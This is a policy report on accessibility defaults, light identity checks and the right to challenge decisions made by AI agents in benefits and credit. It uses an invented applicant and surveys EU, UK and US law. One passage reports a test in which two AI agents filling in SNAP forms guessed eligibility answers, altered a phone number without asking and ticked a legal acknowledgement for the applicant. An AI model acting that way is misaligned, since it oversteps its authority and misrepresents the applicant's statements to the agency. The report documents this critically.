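# Access, light identity checks and the right to challenge decisions made by AI agents

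## Background: from a request to a decision and a challenge

Public bodies, banks, insurers, landlords and employers use automated systems to help decide who gets benefits, health care, credit, housing or work. Many of these systems apply fixed rules or compute a score. A newer kind, the AI agent, is built on a language model and uses software tools to take actions over several steps. An agent can read an application, look up the applicant's wages in a payroll database, fill in the case file and send the applicant a letter. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move from tools that answer questions or support decisions to systems that work out the steps towards a goal, within limits, after a person sets both the goal and the limits.

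US states are at an early stage of using AI in benefit decisions. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) lists chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a New Hampshire project with Google's Gemini to streamline unemployment claims. The only example it lists that comes close to making a decision is a Florida budget item for an AI system to check eligibility for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the federal food benefit once called food stamps).

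A consequential decision affects a person's access to benefits, health care, credit, insurance, housing, education, work or similar things, or the terms on which the person gets them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an act whose main duties begin in January 2027, uses much the same list. Three safeguards affect whether such a decision harms people who qualify: interfaces that work by default in many languages and with different kinds of input, identity checks light enough for eligible people to pass, and ways to dispute a decision or get a human to override it.

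### One application, from start to finish

Teresa Duarte is an invented applicant. She cleans offices, speaks Portuguese, reads some English and goes online with an old phone on prepaid data. Her employer has cut her hours, and she applies for a housing benefit at an agency where an AI agent handles every step. She qualifies under the scheme's rules.

She opens the agency's page and finds a chat window in English. The agent can write Portuguese if she asks, but she has no way of knowing that, and she may close the page. An accessibility default is an access feature, such as a choice of language or screen-reader support, that works without the user asking for it. Some people also need alternative input, meaning any way of using an interface other than standard typing, pointing or touch. Examples are speech, a switch device and the number menus on a basic phone. Anyone who leaves at this point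 has not applied, so the agency's refusal statistics will not include them.

Suppose she gets past that and explains that her hours vary and that her sister sometimes helps with the rent. The agent has to turn this into form fields, and it may enter the sister's help as income. Axios notes that eligible people can lose their benefits because of slightly different income figures on two aid applications. Duarte can also run out of time while she looks for a payslip. The safeguard is still interface design. The agent should show her what it has recorded, in Portuguese, and let her correct it before the application goes any further.

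The next step is identity proofing, which checks that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. The agent requires a passport and a selfie. Duarte's passport has expired and her other card carries her maiden name, so she fails the check even though she is who she says she is. A low-verification flow would ask for little proof at the start and rely on limits, later checks or a human fallback. SNAP has something close to this. Propel, a US company that makes an app for people on benefits, explains in *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* that anyone can file a legally valid application with only a name, an address and a signature. That is too little to establish eligibility, but it sets the filing date and starts the 30-day processing period. An impostor can also file, but no benefits are paid on the basis of filing alone.

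Paperwork can exclude millions of people. According to Propel, 17 million people lost Medicaid coverage for "procedural" reasons during the post-pandemic "unwinding", when states resumed the eligibility checks they had suspended. The figure covers more than identity checks and does not show how many of these people still qualified. AI's role in these losses is unknown.

Duarte gets through on a second try. The agent pulls her wages from a payroll database, finds a figure from before her hours fell, and refuses her. No official has looked at the case, so this is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what counts as meaningful in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the human should review each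 case before the decision takes effect, understand the system and have the authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks are not enough. An official who noticed the outdated wage figure could stop the refusal. This would be an override, which means a human replacing, stopping or reversing what an automated system recommended or did.

Nobody stops it, and Duarte receives a letter. The reason "income above the limit" is useful to her only if she also learns which income, over what period and from what source. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, people should receive this kind of detail about their own case, and instructions on how to challenge the decision, with the decision itself. A general description of how the system works would not help her, and neither would a letter in English. Many people in her position would stop at this point without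 challenging the decision.

If Duarte pursues the matter, she can contest the decision or seek recourse. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to dispute a decision as wrong and have someone who can change it look again. Recourse is what a person can change about their situation to get a different decision next time, assuming the first was correct. Duarte needs contestability, because her hours are already below the limit and recourse, such as advice to work fewer hours, would make no sense.

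Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the distinction a formal shape. An institution wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. It approves the person when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the facts on file, $\hat{p}$ for the model's estimate of the probability and $\tau$ for the threshold the institution has chosen. On their account, evidence of any of the following should make the institution reverse itself by its own standards:

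- The facts on file are wrong, and the correct ones would change the outcome.
- Other models with equally good support disagree about this person.
- A fact that the model never considered settles the matter.

Common explanation tools show how the output shifts when an input changes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such tools can reveal an error somewhere near the person's case without giving sufficient grounds to overturn the decision in that case. The notation suits lending better than a benefit with a fixed income limit, but the first kind of evidence still applies directly, because Duarte's $\tilde{x}$ contains the wrong wage.

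Duarte's appeal should lead to human review, in which a person with the information and authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it. Review is distinct from override, because a reviewer may examine a decision carefully and uphold it, and an official may override a system when no applicant has complained. Duarte can still lose at this last stage if she misses the deadline or if the reviewer has only the payroll record that the agent had.

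### Agents that decide and agents that apply

The agent Duarte deals with works for the agency, but she could also have her own to fill in the application, buy insurance or write her appeal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Gemini already seek help with government. It lists tasks such agents could do for applicants: putting complex rules into plain language, comparing a person's data with the eligibility rules, and watching for entitlements the person has never heard of. It also warns that easily produced applications can swamp an office. The defences an office can deploy fastest, such as fees, often make access less equal.

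Propel tested the second role in 2026 by asking two consumer products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in SNAP applications in California and Florida for a made-up single adult. Both found the right official site and started the right form. Both also guessed answers they hadn't been given, including some that affect eligibility. The supplied phone number had too many digits, and each agent cut it to ten without asking. For the Social Security number, ChatGPT wrote that the applicant had none and would provide it later, while Claude entered that she had applied for one. Both ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal statement. Neither finished within an hour without manual help. Propel submitted nothing and calls the exercise exploratory, so it shows the kinds of errors these agents made but gives no error rate.

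If Duarte's own agent overstates her income, the agency may decide correctly on the application it received, and her complaint is then about a statement with her signature on it. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* borrows categories from human helpers. Assisters explain and prepare without legal liability, preparers are legally responsible for what they submit, and representatives act in the applicant's place. Since AI agents cannot bear liability under current US law, Propel would confine them to assisting and would never let them sign or tick a legal acknowledgement unless the user also sees the full text. Propel's precedent is from 2015, when Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, named itself as its users' authorised representative and faxed SNAP applications to the states. Some states received pages of nothing but symbols. Federal officials issued emergency guidance,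 and Intuit shut the feature down.

Some tools fall between the two roles. Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant* describes an agent, still under development, that navigates benefit portals and fills in the forms. A caseworker then reviews the forms, adds what is missing and submits them.

### Scores, recommendations and agents

Much of the evidence on automated decisions concerns systems that are not agents, and the differences affect what a reviewer can check. A fixed scoring model takes a set list of inputs and returns a number, which stays the same for the same inputs until someone retrains the model. The score is also separate from the decision. The ICO's draft *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose software rates drivers from their social media posts. The rating is profiling, and setting the premium from it with no meaningful human involvement is the automated decision.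 According to the same draft, an automated decision need not involve AI.

An agent chooses which records to open and in what order, and it may choose differently on a second run. A reviewer would need a log of the agent's steps, as well as the data it used, to reconstruct Duarte's refusal.

When software gives a caseworker a recommendation, the caseworker formally makes the decision. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, an employer may use recruitment software either to make recommendations or to decide without a human, but extra safeguards apply in the second case. The distinction can easily blur, because a caseworker who accepts every recommendation within a few seconds contributes little beyond a name on the file.

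### Four measures

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusion | Eligible people who lose a service because of the interface, the identity check or the decision | Eligible people who tried, or all eligible people |
| Wrongful acceptance | People who get a service without being entitled to it, impostors included | Ineligible people who tried, or everyone accepted |
| Appeal rate | Adverse decisions that people formally challenge | All adverse decisions |
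| Overturn rate | Challenged decisions that a reviewer changes, wholly or in part | All challenged decisions |

The choice of denominator can greatly change an error rate. If an identity check passes 5 of 100 impostors and 10,000 honest applicants, wrongful acceptance is 5% of the impostors but about 0.05% of the people accepted. Wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals are also hard to observe, because someone has to independently establish who was eligible. Appeal and overturn rates come directly from office records, which makes them common and tempting to misread.

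The overturn rate among appealed cases does not measure the error rate among all cases, because people with strong evidence, spare time or a helper are more likely to appeal, and many people who receive a wrong decision never do. If an agency refuses 1,000 people and 8 of the 10 who appeal win, the overturn rate is 80%, but the number of wrong refusals among the other 990 could be zero or several hundred.

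### How common automated decisions are

The available figures count organisations or systems rather than decisions, and one large lender may make more decisions in a day than thousands of small firms make in a year. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts the share of UK businesses using automated decision-making in 2024 at 1%, rising to 10% among large businesses. The 1% comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Business Data Survey 2024* (2024), where it is a share of the businesses that handle digitised data (77% of all businesses). The survey defined automated decision-making as deciding "without any human involvement", so a firm where a clerk clicks "approve" on every output could truthfully answer no.

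The ICO warns that many organisations class their systems as decision support, and it infers that full automation is rare because people stay involved. Its own work on recruitment casts doubt on that inference. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their tools as decision support when the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The 1% figure is therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

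In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 5% of businesses that use AI reported automated decision-making, as did 8% of the large ones. Interviewers asked only AI users, who make up 41% of businesses that handle digitised data. That equates to roughly 2% of businesses that handle digitised data, not counting any that automate decisions without AI. The 5% figure can't be read as a doubling since 2024, because the group of businesses asked has changed.

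The ICO cites Bank of England figures showing that 75% of financial firms used AI in 2024 and that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, though only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. In government, the UK's public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, but it also includes tools that only influence a decision or that deal directly with the public. None of these sources counts AI agents separately, but the ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI lists an increase in automated decision-making among the risks of agents.

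## What standards and laws require of interfaces and identity checks

No single rulebook covers an agent like the one that handles Teresa Duarte's application. Her agency would have to draw its rules from web accessibility standards, civil-rights law and guidance on identity checks, most of it written with forms, letters and login screens in mind.

### A specification for the agent's page

The most detailed rules are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. Each criterion has a level, from A (the minimum) through AA to AAA, and laws usually call for A and AA. The current version, 2.2, came out in October 2023 and added nine criteria, which W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2* explains with examples. WCAG is binding only when a law or contract refers to it.

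If the agent asks Duarte to approve her application and drops the request after 60 seconds, W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* counts this as a time limit. The agency can comply in three ways, listed here in W3C's order of preference. It can let her switch the limit off beforehand, or let her lengthen it beforehand to at least ten times the default, which here means ten minutes. It can also warn her before time runs out and give her at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with one simple action, which she must be able to do at least ten times. Auctions and similar live events are exempt, as is any limit longer than 20 hours, so the criterion does not cover a ten-day deadline for sending in payslips.

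Duarte should also not have to give the same answer twice. Under the level A criterion on redundant entry, anything she has already entered in the same process must be filled in automatically or available for her to select, unless re-entry is essential, security depends on it or the old answer is no longer valid. An agent would meet this by carrying her answers from the chat into the form. It should also pass them to a human official, but the criterion applies to web content, so it would not stop the official from asking everything again by phone.

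The level AA criterion on accessible authentication restricts login steps that make people remember a password, solve a puzzle or retype a code. A site may use such a step if it offers another way in, such as an emailed link, or supports aids such as password managers or copy and paste. Level AA also allows sites to ask people to recognise objects in pictures. W3C's examples are about logging in to an account, and the criterion does not clearly extend to one-time identity proofing, although a question about a former address also tests memory.

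NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* reproduces a separate criterion, also at level AA, for mistakes with serious consequences. The criterion covers pages where a user takes on a legal commitment, makes a financial transaction, or changes or deletes stored data. These pages must do at least one of three things: let the user reverse the submission, check the entries for errors and allow corrections, or let the user review and confirm everything before it becomes final.

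Error checking is a weak safeguard when an AI agent enters the data. In Propel's test, both agents shortened a phone number, and a routine format check would have accepted the result. An agency that uses an agent should therefore choose confirmation and show Duarte every value the agent entered, including the ones it inferred.

### Who has to comply, and since when

In Europe, EN 301 549 links WCAG to the law. It is a technical standard for websites, apps, phones, ticket machines and other digital products. Following it is voluntary in principle, but once the European Commission cites a version in the EU's Official Journal, an organisation that meets that version is presumed to comply with the law.

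Version 4.1.1 of EN 301 549 appeared on 2 September 2026 and moves the baseline from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) explains that the older V3.2.1 remains in force until the new version is cited, which the Authority expects on 16 December 2026. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, is therefore premature in treating the change as already in effect. Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, gave a citation date of about 30 November and warns that some national laws refer to the standard without a version number, so the new text could take effect in those countries without further legislation.

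| Law | Whom it binds | Technical standard | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Companies that sell covered products and services in the EU, wherever they are based | EN 301 549 | Since 28 June 2025, with a transition to June 2030 for some older services |
| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies, for their websites and apps | EN 301 549 | In force; tied to this standard since 2021 |
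| EU AI Act, Article 16 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The requirements of the two EU laws above | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| US rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1, level AA | From 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller bodies and special districts |

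If they were in the EU, Duarte's housing agency would fall under the Web Accessibility Directive and her bank under the European Accessibility Act, which covers services including consumer banking and online shopping. Beyond screen design, the Act requires banks to make identification methods and electronic signatures accessible, and to keep customer information no harder than level B2 (upper intermediate) on Europe's scale of language proficiency. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than €2 million are exempt, and larger companies can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden.

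Article 16 of the AI Act makes providers, meaning the companies that develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name, responsible for meeting the accessibility requirements in the other two laws. It adds no accessibility criteria of its own. The Act's 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this duty along with the others for high-risk systems. An agent that assesses eligibility for public benefits is on the high-risk list. An agent that only explains the rules to Duarte or fills in forms for her may well not be. Article 16 would then not apply, even though an inaccessible chat window would still prevent her from using the agent.

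The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the American deadlines by a year. The interim rule came on 20 April, four days before the larger governments had to comply. The department wrote that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to them. It also feared lawsuits, partly because the 2024 rule links to W3C pages that can change without notice. Universities and school associations had asked for more time, and a congressman argued that generative AI could not yet reliably make scientific and mathematical material accessible. Disability organisations replied that the rule had already been considered for 14 years and that delay would penalise institutions that had prepared.

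The April extension of the compliance dates under Title II of the ADA did not change the technical standard. The rule also covers content that a government provides through a contractor, so a state that buys its benefits agent from a vendor remains responsible for the agent's web page or app. A parallel rule covers organisations funded by the US health department. According to the law firm Reed Smith's note *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, that rule still had deadlines of May 2026 or May 2027, depending on the number of employees.

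### Chat, voice and actions

The chat window on a government website is web content, so the criteria apply to its buttons, labels and time limits. But none of them measures whether the agent understands the visitor, so a page can pass every test even if the agent misunderstands Duarte's account of her hours. The chat is also harder to test, because the agent writes new content for each visitor and an auditor can only sample it.

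WCAG does not give users a right to speak to a person. Its criterion on consistent help requires a site that offers help on several pages to put it in the same place on each. W3C includes fully automated contact mechanisms among the forms of help covered, so an agency whose only help is a chatbot in the lower right corner of every page would meet the criterion.

W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* (2025) finds that most WCAG criteria apply with little or no change to apps and other software outside the browser. The document sets no requirements, though the US rule directs governments to it for mobile apps. WCAG2ICT gives smart speakers as an example of devices that may have "closed functionality", meaning that users cannot attach their own assistive technology.

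ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), a draft of the new EN 301 549, covers voice more fully. Where a closed device needs speech to operate it, there must be another way to give input. Where the device reads its screen aloud, the speech must generally be in the language on the screen. People must also be able to turn on an accessibility feature without using the ability they lack, so a blind user should not have to find a visual menu to start the speech output. This is close to having accessibility features on by default, though the user may still have to turn them on. The clauses do not guarantee accurate recognition of a strong accent or impaired speech.

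The criteria cover actions least. The criterion on legal and financial errors is written for cases where the user submits something on a page. If the agency's agent closes Duarte's case overnight because a document is missing, she has no submission to review. The criteria also give her no right to have her own agent admitted to the site.

### Language

None of the criteria requires a publisher to offer Duarte a page in Portuguese. WCAG requires a page to declare its language in the code so that a screen reader can pronounce it, but the publisher chooses the language. W3C notes that EN 301 549 has exempted non-web software from the criterion on marking passages in another language. A blind person using an app may therefore hear an agent's Portuguese read out as if it were English.

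In the United States, a claim to service in another language rests mainly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination based on national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court applied it in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) to a school district that gave Chinese-speaking pupils no help in following lessons in English. In 2000, Executive Order 13166 required federal agencies to plan for "meaningful access" to their own services by people with limited English and to write guidance for the bodies they fund.

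Executive Order 14224 of 1 March 2025 made English the official language of the United States and revoked the 2000 order that required federal agencies to plan services for people with limited English. Agency heads can still decide to offer services in other languages. Title VI still binds a state benefits office that takes federal money, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the 2025 order also directed the Attorney General to withdraw the guidance based on the 2000 order, so states have less guidance on how much Portuguese, for example, an AI agent must handle.

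Regulations issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act set a more specific rule for health programmes with federal health funding. Since July 2024, these programmes have had to get a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. A machine-translated letter refusing treatment would therefore need human review.

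How the rule applies to a conversational agent is less clear. No translator can review a live chat before the patient reads it, so a strict reading would bar the agent from explaining a refusal in Portuguese. On a narrow reading, the rule would not apply, because a language model that writes its answer in Portuguese has not translated any document. The strict reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, but it could leave patients without an explanation until a translator or interpreter is available.

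Canada's Official Languages Act requires federal offices that must serve the public in both English and French to tell people they can choose either language, through notices and in how they open a conversation. Canadians call this the active offer. An agent under the same duty would greet everyone in both languages, so nobody would have to guess, as Duarte did, whether it could write anything but English. The duty applies only in offices that meet conditions such as significant demand, and it covers only English and French, so it would not help a Portuguese speaker.

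### Identity checks and how strict they should be

The main US text on identity proofing is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in July 2025. Federal agencies are supposed to follow it. States don't have to, but vendors and state agencies often use it as a reference, according to *Remote Identity Proofing*, a paper on Medicaid from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research and advocacy group.

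*Identity Verification* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the three steps of a remote identity check. Resolution determines which of the many people called Teresa Duarte is applying. Validation establishes that her documents are genuine and current. Verification establishes that the applicant is the person the documents describe, for instance by comparing a selfie with the photograph. Duarte's expired passport would fail validation, and the maiden name on her other card could cause problems earlier, at resolution.

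The proof these steps require depends on the identity assurance level. In NIST's current volume on proofing, level 1 involves checking core details, such as name and date of birth, against a credible source. The 2017 edition required no proofing at this level, so older descriptions, including those of GAO and CBPP, can mislead. A service that doesn't need to know who its users are can still skip proofing, but that is now a separate option below level 1. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a firmer link between the evidence and the applicant, which need not be a face comparison. Level 3 requires an on-site session with trained staff and a biometric sample.

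An agency is supposed to choose a level by weighing two kinds of risk. NIST's slides set them out: the harm if an impostor gets into the service, which determines the initial level, and the harm that the identity check itself would do at that level, which can justify adjusting it. NIST gives no formula, but a simple version of the trade-off is that a check is worth requiring when

$$q\,d\,L > (1-q)\,f\,W$$

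where $q$ is the share of applicants who are impostors, $d$ the share of impostors the check stops, $L$ the loss from each one who gets through, $f$ the share of honest applicants who fail, and $W$ the harm to each of them.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a $500 benefit and 10 of them are impostors. A check that stops 8 impostors saves $4,000, but if it also turns away 5% of the 990 honest applicants, about 50 people lose a total of about $25,000. With 200 impostors and the same error rates, the result reverses: the check saves $80,000 and withholds $20,000 from 40 honest applicants. The formula leaves out deterrence, since more impostors may apply once people learn that nobody checks. It also counts a dollar lost to fraud as being as bad as a dollar withheld from someone who qualifies, which is a political choice.

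The check can also stop only applicants who pretend to be someone else. CBPP points out that a person who applies under their own name and understates their income will pass. An agency that counts all benefit fraud in $q$ will therefore overestimate what it gains from identity proofing.

The guidelines provide for trusted referees to help people who cannot pass the standard route. Referees are trained staff of the proofing service who can weigh unusual evidence, such as Duarte's two surnames, and make a decision based on risk. An applicant reference is someone who knows the applicant and vouches for them, such as a social worker. Identiverse's *Understanding NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* (2023), slides about an earlier draft, marks referees as required and references as only recommended. NIST also expects agencies to document exceptions and to offer redress that people can find and track,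 with human staff able to override results from automated support tools. The measures it lists include pass and failure rates, how long people take to complete the check and how long complaints take to resolve.

The draft of the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 would not allow a system to identify users only by biological characteristics, such as face or voice. The version still in force is weaker because it only forbids relying on one particular characteristic, so a system could offer a fingerprint check as the alternative to face recognition.

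Banking has its own standards for light identity checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering that bind banks only through national law. These standards let countries allow simplified customer checks where the risk is low, and a revision in February 2025 asks countries to encourage them. In one permitted form, a bank opens the account first and verifies the customer's identity once transactions pass a set threshold. A suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing rules out simplified checks.

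### Low-verification designs

Five designs follow from these texts and from current Medicaid practice. An agency can combine them.

- Self-declaration with later sampling. People who apply for Medicaid on paper sign under penalty of perjury, and CBPP cites federal guidance that the signature is enough for the agency to process the application. The agency can then audit a random sample. It discovers false claims only after paying, so the design suits benefits that are small, recoverable or hard to resell. CBPP argues that Medicaid carries less risk at the application stage than cash aid, because it pays for care.
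- Tiered limits. Weak proof opens a restricted service and stronger proof lifts the restrictions, which keeps $L$ small. India's "small accounts", meant for people without official identity papers, have worked this way: a customer could open one with a signature and a self-attested photograph, but the balance could not exceed 50,000 rupees or monthly withdrawals 10,000.
- Optional or deferred proofing. More than half of the agencies that use remote proofing for Medicaid let applicants skip it. Others could postpone it until after filing, in line with SNAP's minimal filing requirements.
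- Use of data already held. Medicaid applicants usually provide a Social Security number, a date of birth and pay stubs, which the agency checks against other records anyway. CBPP regards a separate identity check on top of this as duplication. The design works badly for people with thin or outdated records.
- A phone or in-person fallback. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, completed a pilot of proofing at post offices in March 2024. A fallback lowers $f$ only if people can reach it. In some Medicaid systems, a person who fails has to call the credit bureau that ran the check, go through similar steps again and then travel to an office.

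An agent can undermine the design that defers identity proofing, because federal rules require proofing before a Medicaid portal shows an applicant information from confidential government databases. Telling Duarte which wage figure the agent found would disclose such information, but she needs the figure to notice that it is out of date. The portal could let her apply and state her own income without proving her identity, and ask for proof only when she wants to see the record. CBPP would prefer that states stop showing applicants confidential data, which would make applying easier but errors harder to spot.

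If a state uses one login for many services and one of them requires identity proofing, the others may end up requiring it too. CBPP therefore favours letting people apply for Medicaid without signing in.

### Duties and practice

The first European cases suggest a wide gap between what laws and standards require organisations to provide and what people receive. Wilson reports that in mid-2026 a French court gave the supermarket chain Carrefour six months to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty for each day after that. Carrefour had argued that it already met 71% of the French national standard, but the court was more interested in whether disabled people could use the site.

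A related case against Auchan, another French retailer, failed. Disabled testers had found problems in 9 of the 13 sections they examined, but the court applied a 2005 French law that covers only companies with revenue of at least €250 million. The European Accessibility Act has no such threshold, and the complainants have appealed.

Regulators elsewhere have barely begun enforcement. Danish officials were monitoring 86 websites, 16 products and 26 companies in February 2026, according to notes from the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026). They were using only dialogue, would not actively enforce the rules until the harmonised standards were in place, and did not intend to challenge companies that claimed an undue burden.

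Even government agencies do not always follow official guidance on identity checks. GAO found in 2024 that 21 of 24 major federal agencies used Login.gov for identity proofing although it did not fully meet NIST's guidelines, and 12 agencies named this as a problem. Identity checks can also go beyond what the law requires. According to CBPP, about half of US states run them for Medicaid and ten make them compulsory for online applications, though in most cases no federal rule requires this.

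## What laws and design frameworks require for challenging a decision

Teresa Duarte's options after a refusal depend on which law covers the agency and how much of the decision the AI agent made. In the United States she would probably start with general welfare law rather than AI law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and the large benefit programmes have their own appeals procedures. A household refused SNAP has 90 days to request a hearing, and the state then has 60 days to hold it and decide. The deadlines are the same whether a clerk or an AI agent refused the application.

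Laws on automated decisions matter more where no such appeal exists, as in most lending, renting and hiring. Six of them compare as follows.

| Law | What triggers it | Reasons owed | Who reviews | By when | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic | A human at the organisation | One month to answer a request, extendable by two | Data protection authorities, courts |
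| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A decision that rests on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody: the right is to an explanation | No period set | National authorities |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A human at the organisation | No period in the safeguards article | ICO, courts |
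| Colorado SB 26-189 | A system that materially influences a consequential decision | A plain-language account of the system's role | A human, in a "meaningful" review | 30 days for the account | Attorney General |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces human decision-making, wholly or substantially | On request, the logic and how the business used the output | A human who can overturn the decision, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | 45 days to answer a request for reasons, extendable by 45 | Privacy agency, Attorney General |
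| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | None specified | A human, "when appropriate" | "Timely" | The agencies and the White House budget office |

None of the six guarantees a first reviewer from outside the organisation that made the decision.

### The European right and two court rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can state their view, contest the decision and have a human at the organisation intervene. Where a law authorises the decision, as it would for most benefits, that law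 has to supply the safeguards. Duarte's rights against a benefits agency would therefore vary between EU countries.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened the article's reach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

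The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the German case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A benefits agency that buys eligibility scores from a vendor can't safely assume that an official's signature takes its refusals outside Article 22.

The second ruling concerned what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough, because she could not follow it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy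 has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Where the proposed change to Article 22 stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the right as a permission, so that organisations may take solely automated decisions if one of the three exceptions applies. The proposal is in the data half of the Digital Omnibus; the AI half postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception to automate refusals must show that automation is necessary. A critic can object that a human could have made the decision, but under the proposal that objection would be irrelevant.

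The member states have changed their position more than once. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise text that dropped the change. The change partly returned in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, which has a recital that again provides that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could take it. The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), seems to restore the wording of a personal right and lists the same safeguards as today.

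Germany and Poland led a blocking minority that stopped that text in late June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The member states agreed a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks can begin only when the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament may take a while to reach one. Its camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

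The package would also affect people's requests for their own data, which many would use to find out why they were refused. The Commission wanted to let organisations reject requests from people who use this right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That might include a request made to prepare an appeal against a loan refusal. The June draft appears to narrow this ground for rejection to abusive intent, which the organisation would have to demonstrate.

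### The AI Act: oversight without an appeal

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Stopping an agent is harder than ignoring a score, because the agent may already have sent Duarte a letter and closed her file.

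Article 14 therefore provides for an override, but it gives Duarte no right to request one. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision was not solely automated. It gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered, so she would use the explanation in whatever appeal other law gives her.

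Article 14 has the same postponed dates as the accessibility duty in Article 16, so it will apply to systems for benefits and credit from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for classifying them. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either.

### The UK: permission with safeguards

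The UK used to ban solely automated decisions, with some exceptions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to take them on most of the legal grounds that data protection law recognises. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. The ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person has given explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

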